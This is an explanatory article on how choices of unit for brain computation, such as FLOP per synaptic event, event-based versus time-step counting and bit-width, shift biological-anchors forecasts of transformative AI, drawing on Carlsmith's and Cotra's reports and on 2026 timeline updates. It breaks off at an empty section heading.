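# How brain operation units affect compute-based AI timeline forecasts

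## How a brain estimate becomes a forecast date

Compute-based AI forecasts assume that computing power is the main bottleneck to building advanced systems. In the brain-based version, a forecaster estimates how much computation a human brain performs, works out how much it would take to train a machine of comparable ability, and then estimates the year when a developer could afford that much computation. The usual target is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

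The best-known version of this method comes from two 2020 reports from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* estimated the brain's computation. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* used that estimate to forecast when training a transformative model would become affordable, with a median of about 2050. Cotra abandoned that date in 2022, and most forecasts from late 2026 fall well before it. The calculation still helps show how a brain estimate affects a forecast date, because every step in it is explicit.

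Brains do not perform floating-point operations as computers do, so someone has to decide how many of these operations a given amount of brain activity equals. Reasonable choices can differ by a factor of ten or more, and the difference affects every later step of the forecast.

### From synapses to FLOP/s

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a format like scientific notation, with some significant digits and an exponent. FLOP/s is how many of these operations a machine does each second. The quantities are very large, so forecasters write 1e15 for a one followed by fifteen zeros, and call a factor of ten an order of magnitude, or OOM.

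Nerve impulses pass between brain cells at junctions called synapses, and each arrival of an impulse at a synapse is a synaptic event. Cotra, drawing on Carlsmith, estimated that the brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, each with roughly 0.1 to 2 events per second. Multiplying these gives 1e13 to 2e15 synaptic events per second across the whole brain.

To get FLOP/s, the forecaster multiplies again, by the number of FLOP per event. A unit convention is a rule for choosing that number. At one FLOP per event, the brain runs at 1e13 to 2e15 FLOP/s, and at a hundred, every figure rises by two orders of magnitude. The right number depends on how much of a synapse's behaviour matters for thinking, which neuroscientists have not settled.

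Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and compared four routes to an estimate:

- Model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it does, and add up the cost. The synapse count above belongs to this route.
- Take a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, such as the retina, and scale up.
- Use the brain's energy budget, together with the physical limit on how little energy a computation can use, to set a ceiling.
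- Use the communication bandwidth inside the brain. Carlsmith discussed this one only briefly.

Carlsmith gave most weight to the mechanistic route and found estimates of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and saw a less than 10% chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed. The median of about 1e15 applies to one particular type of brain model.

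These are estimates of how much compute would be enough. A more efficient program might need much less, and Carlsmith's argument does not require the brain to do anything resembling a FLOP. So 1e15 FLOP/s is not the brain's speed in the way that 4e17 FLOP/s was the speed of Fugaku, a 2020 supercomputer. Carlsmith also assumed adequate memory and bandwidth, which often limit a machine's performance in practice.

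### From running a model to training one

If matching a brain takes about 1e15 FLOP/s, hardware that fast already existed in 2020. Carlsmith noted that a single V100 chip, at around $10,000, delivered about 1e14 FLOP/s. Older forecasts, notably those of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, emphasised the date at which hardware would match the brain. A basic objection is that the hardware also needs software, which may be harder to develop.

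The distinction between training and running a machine learning model makes this objection more precise. Training produces the model by adjusting its parameters (the numbers stored inside it) over a great many examples, and running means using the finished model. Training takes far more computation than a single run because it involves running the unfinished model many times. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier called ResNet-152, which uses about 1e10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

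A brain estimate in FLOP/s describes the computing power needed to run a system comparable to the brain. Cotra's biological anchors convert it into an estimate of the total computation needed to train a transformative model. Each anchor uses a quantity from biology as a stand-in for that total.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest to calculate. If the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s, it performs 1e24 FLOP in the first 32 years of life, which is about 1e9 seconds. Someone who counts ten FLOP for every one counted here would get 1e25. For comparison, training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 1e23 FLOP. Cotra adjusted the lifetime figure upwards before using it, reasoning that machines learn less efficiently than people.

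The neural network anchors involve more steps. Cotra assumed a model about as computationally large as a brain and estimated how much computation it would take to train with 2020 methods. She began with 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain and added one OOM as a brain-to-machine adjustment, so the model performs 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. (A subjective second is the time in which a model processes as much data as a person does in one second.) She then used the typical ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks to infer that the model would have about 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

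The remaining ingredient is a scaling law, an empirical formula for how the demands of training grow with the size of a model. Cotra's version is

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

where F is FLOP per subjective second, P is the number of parameters, and K·P^α is the number of data points the model needs, with α around 0.8. H is the effective horizon length: roughly, how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. Because Cotra derived P from F, the brain estimate enters this product twice.

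The horizon length, H, was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one learning to run a research programme might wait years for it. Cotra therefore split the neural network anchor into short, medium and long horizons. The median compute requirement ranged from about 1e31 FLOP for the short horizon to about 1e38 FLOP for the long one.

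Cotra then gave each anchor a weight, the probability that it describes the cheapest way to train a transformative model with 2020 methods:

| Anchor | Basis for the training requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation of one human brain from birth to age 32 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within about 17 minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, feedback within about 12 days | 30% |
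| Neural network, long horizon | The same, feedback within about 32 years | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-sized computation, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | Computation of all animal nervous systems since neurons first appeared | 10% |
| None of these | Requirement larger than the evolution anchor | 10% |

Cotra made clear that the weights are judgements. The lifetime anchor got only 5%, partly because it implied a fair chance that a training run already feasible in 2020 would have been enough, and no company had produced such a system. Cotra treated the long-horizon network as a cautious default, with about an 80% chance that it or something needing less compute would work.

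Five of the six anchors, which together carry 80% of the weight, take the human brain's FLOP/s as a direct input. The sixth, the evolution anchor, uses a similar conversion to FLOP/s for much smaller nervous systems, so changing the unit convention can shift all six.

### From a requirement to a date

The other half of the forecast concerns money and progress. Epoch AI, a research group that published a visual guide to Cotra's report in 2022, separates it into three trends: how much a developer will spend on one training run, how much computation a dollar buys, and how far better algorithms reduce the computation needed. A transformative model becomes affordable in the first year in which

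spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain since 2020 ≥ training requirement with 2020 algorithms

The left-hand side is effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year. If algorithms have become ten times as efficient since 2020, a run of 1e27 FLOP counts as 1e28. Cotra instead applied the algorithmic gain to the other side by lowering the requirement over time, which is equivalent.

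The compute requirement is a probability distribution, so the forecast date is too. The forecast probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the requirement distribution that lies below the compute a developer could afford by then. Cotra assumed no transformative AI this century in the case where every anchor was too low. Epoch AI reports the resulting probabilities as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid implying too much precision.

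### How the dates have moved

In 2022 Cotra moved the median to about 2040, partly because of a lower bar for transformative AI. Cotra had come to think that automating AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers could then develop the remaining capabilities.

Cotra's more recent forecasts concern other milestones, so they are not directly comparable with the old median. In January 2026, Cotra wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that a self-sufficient AI population, one that could maintain and copy itself if every human died, might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. In a later post there, Cotra guessed that in about four years, losing its AIs would harm AI research more than losing its humans would.

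METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had investigated the AI developer Anthropic and found that its progress over the past year was about twice as fast as in the year before. In the latest statement, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (6 November 2026), Cotra (2026) wrote that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (roughly, AI that does almost everything better than people) within a year. This extrapolation is conditional and should not be read as a new median forecast.

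Other forecasts from the same month spanned more than a decade. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They put the probability of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

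Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replied that people were updating too quickly. Faster AI research is evidence about the automation of AI research, but going from there to superhuman ability in every field may depend on data that is slow to collect. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reported that the researcher Ege Erdil, whose forecast was at the long end, gave a median of 2040 for full automation. Erdil still gave about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029.

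Part of this spread arises because the forecasts predict the dates of different events, a point Mowshowitz (2026) made about the whole discussion in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The evidence has also changed since Cotra's 2020 report, which relied on an estimate of the brain's computation. The November forecasts rely heavily on measured progress in AI research. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) falls between the two approaches. It extrapolates growth in compute and algorithms, which Cotra used in the affordability half of her calculation.

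### What a unit convention could be worth

Suppose two forecasters agree about everything except the number of FLOP in a synaptic event, and their numbers differ by a factor k. Their brain estimates then differ by log₁₀ k OOMs. Let e be the elasticity, the number of OOMs by which the training requirement moves when the brain estimate moves by one OOM, and let effective compute grow by g OOMs a year. Their dates differ by roughly

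years = e × log₁₀ k / g

This is only approximate, since growth is not constant and the full forecast mixes several anchors. The result depends a good deal on the growth rate. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's assumptions implied growth of about 3.6-fold a year, but the actual figure was nearer 10.7-fold. With an elasticity of one, a tenfold change in the brain estimate moves the forecast date by about 1.8 years at the slower rate and about one year at the faster rate.

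We still need to work out how many years each convention moves the forecast under each anchor, given that elasticities differ and some changes of unit may cancel out. We also need to compare those shifts with the uncertainty about algorithms, meaning how efficiently machines learn compared with brains and how fast they improve. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain covers four OOMs, while Cotra's three horizon ranges, which reflect uncertainty about how machines would have to learn, together cover nine.

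## From a synaptic event to a number of FLOP

The brain estimate that Cotra took from Carlsmith is a product of three numbers:

brain FLOP/s = synapses × events per synapse per second × FLOP per event

Researchers can measure the number of synapses and the average firing rate, though not very well, but the number of FLOP per synaptic event is a modelling choice. Counting FLOP only when an impulse arrives at a synapse is also a modelling choice. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals, so the number of updates per second replaces the firing rate in the formula.

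### Counting the events

The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons. Each has branching dendrites that collect signals, a cell body, and an axon that carries signals away. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires an impulse, called a spike, that runs down the axon to its synapses. There the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that change the voltage of the neuron on the other side.

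An average neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, for a total of 1e14 to 1e15 in the brain. This range is still a factor of ten wide, partly because synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death.

The firing rate is harder to estimate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living animals mostly show rates between 0.01 and 10 times a second. Even these rates may be too high, since electrodes tend to detect the more active neurons. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that recordings could miss them.

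Carlsmith therefore gave most weight to evidence about energy. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that the cortex has enough energy for an average of 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. Choosing parameters that all understate the energy a spike uses raised this only to 0.94. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body. The research group AI Impacts combined several kinds of evidence into a range of 0.1 to 2, which Cotra used and Carlsmith rounded to 0.1 to 1.

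The rounded range gives 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic events per second in the brain. Some of the experts he consulted preferred a rate of about 10 per second, which would raise the upper end tenfold. Several older estimates used 100, which he thought was too high.

### What one event costs

The simplest estimate is one FLOP per synaptic event. Leaving learning aside, a spike at a synapse raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, called its weight. A program can imitate this by adding the weight to a running total, which takes one FLOP.

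A count of two FLOP per synaptic event comes from artificial neural networks, where the program multiplies each unit's output by a weight and adds the result to a total. Engineers call these two steps a multiply-accumulate and count them as either one operation or two FLOP. But a spike either happens or doesn't, so the weight is only ever multiplied by one or zero, which makes the multiplication unnecessary. A unit's output is also more like a firing rate than a single spike. A neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate, so the two FLOP would have to cover several events. Carlsmith concluded that the comparison supports fewer than two FLOP per event.

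Real synapses are more complicated than this. A spike may or may not release a packet of chemicals, and the probability ranges from under 10% at some release sites to over 90% at others. The computer scientist Barak Pearlmutter pointed out in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter* that the probability also depends on how recently the synapse has been active. He was unsure how much computation this would add but guessed it might not be much, since a synapse probably stores very little information about its own state. Drawing a random number from a simple distribution takes little compute, but the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter thought it an open question whether the brain uses the randomness in a more elaborate way, which might take more.

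Counts are higher when they include the timing of the response. After a spike arrives, channels in the receiving neuron's membrane open and then close, so the effect on its voltage rises and fades over some milliseconds. In a 2010 estimate, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar treated the shape of this response as central to what a synapse computes. He counted 40 FLOP for a response lasting 20 milliseconds, at least one more for multiplying by the weight, and at least ten for learning, or about 50 in all. With 240 trillion synapses and five spikes a second, the total is about 6e16 FLOP/s, which he meant as a lower bound.

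The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone seems to have agreed with Sarpeshkar that the timing matters while still thinking that 40 is too many. He told Carlsmith that a model without the time course would give the wrong output, because it matters whether incoming spikes coincide. But he also expected that the calculation could be simplified or left out.

Sarpeshkar's count also affects his estimate of the brain's energy efficiency. Sarpeshkar (2012), in *Ultra Low-Power Biomedical and Bio-Inspired Systems*, put it at about 0.2 femtojoules per floating-point operation (a femtojoule is 1e-15 joules). At 6e16 FLOP/s, this implies 12 watts, which fits the usual estimates of 10 to 20 watts for the brain. Counting the same events as one FLOP each would give about 10 femtojoules per operation, making the brain appear fifty times less efficient.

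Carlsmith used 100 FLOP per event as his upper figure. It covers Sarpeshkar's 40 FLOP and leaves some room for mechanisms that a simple model might miss, but it isn't a count of anything in particular. Pearlmutter called a budget of 100 full-precision FLOP "pretty pessimistic".

In 2005, the futurist Ray Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per event, ten times as many. He assumed 1e14 connections that each reset in five milliseconds, which gives about 1e16 transactions and therefore 1e19 calculations per second. He offered this figure as an upper bound for a simulation detailed enough to reproduce someone's personality.

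Marblestone thought that thousands of FLOP per event would be "very strange", according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone*. One reason was that a synapse contains a limited number of mechanisms that could compute, and each is somewhat random. This is a good objection to the claim that a synapse needs 1,000 FLOP by itself. It is weaker against Kurzweil's figure, which was meant to include interactions in the dendrites.

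### Dendrites and the decision to fire

When two signals reach the same branch of a dendrite together, they can interact, so that their combined effect is larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. A model that only adds up a neuron's inputs leaves this out.

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested why the extra computation may be limited. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, and that an addition takes one FLOP and a nonlinear function takes ten. A simple model adds the inputs and applies one function to the total, which requires 1,010 FLOP. A more realistic model might split the inputs among ten branches, apply a function to each branch, and combine the results at the cell body, which requires 1,120 FLOP. Each branch adds only 11 FLOP, and because dendrites form a tree, there can't be more branch functions than inputs. Even in the extreme case,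 the total rises by a factor of about eleven. If this is right, dendrites add about one order of magnitude to the compute estimate, compared with three for Kurzweil.

As Carlsmith also noted, this argument assumes that the program performs all 1,000 additions every time. If each synapse receives one spike a second, only about one of the 1,000 inputs is active in any millisecond, and a count based on events assigns it one FLOP. If the branch functions still need recalculating every millisecond, a neuron with 100 branches requires about 1,100 FLOP in that time. Dendrites can therefore add relatively little to the compute of a program that updates everything, but a great deal to a count based on events. Published models of dendrites generally use fewer than 100 branches, and the branch functions may not need recalculating so often.

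The same issue comes up with the neuron's decision to fire. Synapses outnumber neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 to one, so one might expect the cost of firing decisions to be negligible. But if a program checks each neuron every millisecond and charges for each synapse once a second or less, the difference mostly disappears. Carlsmith compared several neuron models, scaled up to 1e11 neurons:

| Neuron model | Cost per step | Length of step | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
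|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold function, as in artificial networks | 1 FLOP | 10 ms | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich model | 13 FLOP | 1 ms | about 1e15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 120 FLOP | 0.1 ms | about 1e17 |
| Seven-layer neural network | about 1e7 multiply-accumulates | 1 ms | 1e21 to 2e21 |

The Hodgkin–Huxley model is a classic of neuroscience that describes the electrical currents through a neuron's membrane with a set of differential equations. Eugene Izhikevich reduced this kind of model to two equations in 2003. In his own comparison the short version reproduced 21 features of real neurons at about a hundredth of the cost, while he got 19 from the Hodgkin–Huxley model. (The longer model can probably do the others too, but Izhikevich didn't find the right settings in a reasonable time.)

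The last row comes from a 2020 experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues. They trained an artificial network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, and needed seven layers to do it well. At two FLOP per multiply-accumulate, the network requires about 2e10 FLOP/s per neuron, or 2e21 FLOP/s for the brain. When they removed NMDA receptor currents from the simulation, a much smaller network with one hidden layer was enough.

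This is probably the best evidence for a very high estimate, but it is only one result. Beniaguev and colleagues described the size of their network as an upper bound, since a smaller one might also work. The network also predicted each spike and voltage very precisely, which thinking may not require. Carlsmith found the result suggestive but thought that even the Hodgkin–Huxley model includes more detail than the brain's performance depends on. He used a range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s for firing decisions and considered the Izhikevich figure a decent default.

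These figures all assume that the program runs continuously. Sarpeshkar used the Hodgkin–Huxley figure of 1,200 FLOP per millisecond but seems to have counted it only when a neuron fires. At five spikes a second, 1e11 neurons then need 6e14 FLOP/s, 200 times less than the 1.2e17 FLOP/s needed to run the same model continuously.

### Learning

Synapses change with experience, and a machine that matches the brain must also be able to learn. Researchers have no agreed theory of how the brain learns, so Carlsmith looked at how much compute various learning rules would need.

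Hebbian rules, the oldest learning rules, strengthen or weaken a synapse depending on the activity of the neurons on both sides, and take perhaps three to five FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the standard method in machine learning, sends corrections backwards through the network. This takes about as much compute as running the network forwards, so it roughly doubles the total. A more complex model by Benna and Fusi gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, which might help the brain learn new things without overwriting old ones. It could take 2 to 30 times as much compute as a model with one variable per synapse.

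The brain's energy use is also evidence of how much compute learning requires. Lennie estimated that more than half the energy of the neocortex goes to ordinary signalling, which leaves less than half for everything else, including learning. If computation is roughly proportional to energy, learning would at most double the compute needed for signalling alone. That proportionality is quite uncertain, since some processes that use little energy take a lot of compute to simulate.

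Some kinds of learning are also slow. In adult mice, only 3 to 5% of the small spines on which many synapses sit appeared or disappeared over two weeks, so these changes are very rare compared with 1e14 events a second. Carlsmith settled on 1 to 100 FLOP per event for learning, but thought the true number might be less than one. He also called learning one of the largest uncertainties in the estimate.

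He added no compute for other kinds of signalling. Brain cells also communicate through slowly diffusing chemicals, direct electrical connections and local electric fields, and non-neuronal cells called glia seem to help process information. Most of these mechanisms are slower, less precise or rarer than ordinary synaptic signalling. For example, releasing one packet of a neuropeptide can take several hundred spikes. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, so they would roughly double the total if each needed as much compute as a neuron. Electrical connections are the least certain case because they are fast and might need updating at every step.

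### How 1e13 and 1e17 are built up

The two ends of the range for synapses are:

- **Low:** 1e14 synapses × 0.1 events per second × 1 FLOP = 1e13 FLOP/s
- **High:** 1e15 synapses × 1 event per second × 100 FLOP = 1e17 FLOP/s

The estimates differ by four orders of magnitude. Two come from measurements and two from the number of FLOP per event, so better measurements could remove at most two of the four.

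Firing decisions have the same range, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, and so does learning, except that it might need less than 1e13. Adding all three would give about 3e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s, but Carlsmith didn't add them because the inputs are too rough for a factor of three to be meaningful.

The agreement between the three ranges doesn't confirm them, because he didn't work them out independently. He started from one FLOP per event, then considered what 10 to 100 times as much would cover. The central figure of 1e15 FLOP/s fits many combinations of event rate and FLOP per event, such as 1e14 events a second at ten FLOP each, or 1e15 events a second at one FLOP each.

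### Events or time steps

The estimates so far count FLOP at a synapse only when a spike arrives. The alternative is to count them at every step of a simulation, whether or not a spike has arrived. At one step per millisecond, each synapse needs 1,000 updates a second. This is 1,000 times the number of events if the synapse receives one spike a second, and 10,000 times if it receives only 0.1 spikes a second.

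In their 2008 roadmap to whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated what it would take to run a working copy of a particular brain. They counted computation per time step. For a network of simple spiking neurons, they assumed 1e15 connections, ten FLOP per connection per step and 1,000 steps per second. These multiply to 1e19 FLOP/s, although their table gives 1e18, an inconsistency that Carlsmith noticed. Counting one event per second at each connection instead, still at ten FLOP each, would give 1e16 FLOP/s.

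After a spike, the current at a synapse keeps changing for a while, and so may other quantities such as its calcium level. Most programs therefore recalculate these quantities at small time steps. An event-driven program instead keeps a queue of upcoming spikes and jumps from one to the next. This works well when a formula gives the state of the system after any interval, as it does for the simplest spiking models. If a current fades exponentially, for example, the program can calculate its new value from its last value and the time elapsed.

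A program can also use steps for the neurons and events for the synapses. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap gives formulas for the cost of the different methods, which come down to the following numbers of operations per second:

- **Events only:** N × p × F
- **Steps for neurons, events for synapses:** N/dt + N × p × F

Here N is the number of neurons, p is the number of synapses per neuron, F is the firing rate and dt is the length of a step. With 10,000 synapses per neuron, one spike a second and steps of 0.1 milliseconds, each neuron needs 10,000 updates a second and its synapses receive 10,000 events a second. Counting the updates therefore only doubles the number of operations, and the roadmap treats the two methods as about equally fast.

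Updating the synapses at every step as well would take N × p/dt operations, or 1e8 per neuron. That is four orders of magnitude more than counting events, or three with steps of one millisecond. The large increase comes from updating the synapses at every step, so a simulation can avoid it by updating only its neurons that way. A large 2009 simulation by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues did this, with one-millisecond steps for neurons and event-based updates for synapses.

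Detailed simulations can use far more computation than either kind of estimate implies. The roadmap describes one from 2006 with 22 million neurons and 11 billion synapses, in which the synapses accounted for most of the computation. It ran on hardware with a nominal speed of 11.5 trillion FLOP/s and took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second of activity. That is about six million FLOP of available capacity per synapse for each simulated second. The figure is weak evidence of how much computation a brain-like machine would need, because some of that capacity must have gone unused and nobody was trying to find the program that could do the same job with the least computation.

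Carlsmith chose to count synaptic events rather than time steps. He compared spending FLOP on an idle synapse to the way much AI hardware multiplies by zero, an inefficiency that engineers can try to remove and that the task itself needn't involve. But he listed this choice first among the reasons his range might be too low. Even at one FLOP per step, updating 1e14 to 1e15 synapses 1,000 times per second would take 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s, and the lower figure is already the top of his range.

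The disagreement is mostly about whether synapses do anything between spikes that affects thinking and can't be summarised in a short formula. Learning seems the most likely place to find such a process. Some forms of learning depend on timing differences of a few milliseconds between spikes, and some models have variables that keep changing after a spike.

Anyone who switches from counting events to counting time steps should also reconsider the number of FLOP for each. Sarpeshkar's 40 FLOP cover a response that lasts 20 milliseconds, or two FLOP for each one-millisecond step. Assigning the full 40 to every step would count the same response many times.

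### Two rules applied to the same brain

Two estimates from the 1990s show how much the counting rule alone can matter. They can be compared fairly only if both start from the same number of events. A lecture by the bioengineer Gert Cauwenberghs gives a convenient figure of 1e15 events per second, based on 1e15 synapses each firing once a second.

In 1996, Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, counted one bit of information per event and divided by 64, because the largest supercomputers of the time worked with 64-bit numbers. For 1e15 events per second, this gives about 1.6e13 FLOP/s. In 1998, Bostrom counted five bits per event and treated each bit as one operation, which gives 5e15 operations per second. The results differ by a factor of 320, or 2.5 orders of magnitude, for the same synaptic activity.

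Neither rule is a good way to count FLOP. Freitas's rule probably gives too low a figure, because a processor that adds two 64-bit numbers doesn't carry out 64 separate synaptic events. Bostrom's rule probably gives too high a figure, because one addition can handle a whole five-bit number.

The published estimates differ by much more than a factor of 320 because Freitas and Bostrom also made different assumptions about the brain. Freitas assumed 1e10 neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing 10 times a second. Bostrom assumed 1e11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, firing 100 times a second. This gives 1e14 synaptic events per second for Freitas and 5e16 for Bostrom, a factor of 500. Multiplying by the factor of 320 gives a total difference of 160,000 times, or 5.2 orders of magnitude. Slightly more than half of those orders of magnitude come from the synapse counts and firing rates.

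In most of the literature, the counting rule matters even less. Carlsmith reviewed estimates of this type running from about 1e12 to 1e17 and cautioned that they differ mainly because of synapse counts and firing rates. Merkle, Kurzweil and Tegmark, for example, all counted one operation per event. In 1989, Ralph Merkle assumed 1e15 synapses and ten impulses a second, and got 1e16. In 1999, Kurzweil assumed 1e14 connections and 200 calculations a second, and got 2e16. In 2017, Max Tegmark assumed 1e15 connections and one firing a second, and got 1e15. The spread of published figures is therefore a poor guide to how much the choice of unit matters.

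It also means agreement between these estimates is weak evidence, since most of them would be wrong together if synaptic events were the wrong thing to count. Carlsmith gave the example of someone who doesn't understand computers trying to estimate the speed of a V100 chip from its parts. The chip has about 2e10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 1e9 times a second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2e19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times what the chip can do.

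In local brain networks of thousands of neurons, recorded activity seems to vary along only about ten independent dimensions. This suggests that a model of whole groups of neurons might be enough to capture what the brain computes, in which case an estimate that counts every synaptic event would be too high. The estimate could also be too low, if important computation happens inside neurons at a level nobody has thought to count.

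### The size of each choice

The table compares each choice with one FLOP per event unless noted otherwise. The rules for how many FLOP to count per event are alternatives, so a forecaster would use only one. Some are just counting conventions, while others would be right or wrong depending on how the brain works. The last two rows are measurements, included for comparison.

| Choice | Size in OOMs | What it depends on |
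|---|---|---|
| One bit per event, 64 bits per FLOP (Freitas) | −1.8 | Bookkeeping |
| One addition per event | 0 | Baseline |
| Multiply-accumulate counted as two FLOP | +0.3 | Bookkeeping |
| Five bits per event, one operation per bit (Bostrom) | +0.7 | Bookkeeping |
| 40 FLOP per event (Sarpeshkar) | +1.6 | Whether the time course of a synapse's response matters |
| 100 FLOP per event (Carlsmith's upper figure) | +2 | How much a simple model leaves out |
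| 1,000 calculations per event (Kurzweil) | +3 | How much computation dendrites do |
| Updating every synapse each millisecond, compared with one event per second | +3 | Whether a formula can summarise what happens between spikes |
| The same, compared with 0.1 events per second | +4 | As above |
| Steps of 0.1 ms instead of 1 ms | +1 | How precise the timing has to be |
| Synapse count of 1e15 instead of 1e14 | +1 | Measurement |
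| Firing rate of 2 per second instead of 0.1 | +1.3 | Measurement |

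## Bit-width, precision and units that cancel

A choice of unit moves a forecast only if it changes one side of the calculation and leaves the other alone. The forecast date is the first year in which the supply of effective compute, S, reaches the training requirement, R. If a forecaster switches to a unit k times smaller, both numbers become k times larger, and the condition

k × S ≥ k × R

holds in exactly the same years as S ≥ R.

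Carlsmith compared his project to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out whether you have enough to build another. Counting in half-bricks doubles both the number in the bridge and the number you have, so it doesn't change whether you have enough.

Suppose that training takes 1e30 FLOP, that a developer can afford 1e26 FLOP today, and that the affordable amount grows tenfold every two years. The developer can then afford the training run in eight years. With a unit half the size, the requirement is 2e30 and the developer starts from 2e26, which still takes eight years. If the forecaster rescales only the requirement, the forecast becomes about 8.6 years, and the extra 0.6 years is an error.

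A forecaster who changes the unit has to convert every quantity measured in FLOP, and some are easy to miss. In the neural network anchors, halving the unit doubles both the brain estimate and the ratio of FLOP to parameters that Cotra used to set model size, so the parameter count stays the same and the requirement exactly doubles. If the forecaster doubles the brain estimate but keeps the old ratio, the parameter count also doubles and the requirement rises by a factor of 2^1.8, or about 3.5. The algorithmic gain needs no correction because it is a ratio of two FLOP counts.

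### A multiply-accumulate as one operation or two

Chipmakers count a multiply-accumulate as two FLOP, even though the chip does both steps in one instruction. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) shows the calculation for an older NVIDIA chip, the K40. The chip has 15 processing blocks, each of which can finish 64 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle, and it runs at 745 million cycles per second. It can therefore do about 0.7 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, which NVIDIA advertised as 1.43 trillion FLOP/s.

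If a brain has 1e15 synaptic events per second and each needs one multiply-accumulate, the brain needs 1e15 multiply-accumulates per second, or 2e15 FLOP/s. A V100 chip can do at most 6.25e13 multiply-accumulates per second, or 1.25e14 FLOP/s, so matching the brain takes 16 chips in either unit. Dividing the brain's multiply-accumulates by the FLOP/s figure in NVIDIA's brochure mixes the units and gives eight.

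This mistake is easy to make because machine learning papers use both conventions. The 2015 paper that introduced ResNet-152, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* by He and colleagues, counted a multiply-add as one FLOP and gave 11.3 billion for one image. By NVIDIA's convention the same network uses 22.6 billion. The usual formula for the cost of training a language model, six FLOP per parameter per token, follows NVIDIA's convention. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

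A related choice is to count only an addition for each event, which is a claim about the brain. This halves the number of FLOP, but the V100's fastest circuits, called tensor cores, perform only multiply-accumulates, so an addition alone uses as much of the chip as an addition with a multiplication. On that hardware, 1e15 additions a second also need 16 chips. Counting one FLOP per event instead of two therefore makes little difference to the cost, unless someone builds chips that skip the multiplication.

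### The price of a FLOP depends on its width

Bit-width is a harder case because the same chip can process narrower numbers faster. Single-precision numbers have 32 bits and half-precision numbers have 16. The rates below come from *NVIDIA V100* (Lockwood, 2025). The last column uses Carlsmith's price of $10,000 per chip and assumes the chips run at peak speed.

| Type of calculation on a V100 | Peak FLOP/s | Chips for 1e15 FLOP/s | Cost of chips |
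|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 7.8e12 | 128 | $1.28 million |
| 32-bit | 1.57e13 | 64 | $640,000 |
| 16-bit, ordinary circuits | 3.14e13 | 32 | $320,000 |
| 16-bit, tensor cores | 1.25e14 | 8 | $80,000 |

Carlsmith's figure of about 1e14 FLOP/s matches only the last row. Using the V100's single-precision rate instead would make the brain's compute eight times as expensive, a difference of 0.9 OOMs.

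In the first three rows, the rate doubles each time the width halves, so the chip always handles about 5e14 bits a second. The width therefore cancels out of some conversions based on bits. Carlsmith cites a 2012 estimate by Martins and colleagues that the brain's synapses process about 5e16 bits a second. Dividing by 64, as Freitas did with his own figure, gives 7.8e14 operations a second, which would take 100 V100s doing 64-bit arithmetic. Dividing by 16 gives four times as many operations, but the chip also does 16-bit arithmetic four times as fast, so it would still take 100 V100s.

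With tensor cores it drops to 25. The further factor of four comes from specialising in one kind of operation, not from the width of the numbers.

### The price behind Cotra's forecast

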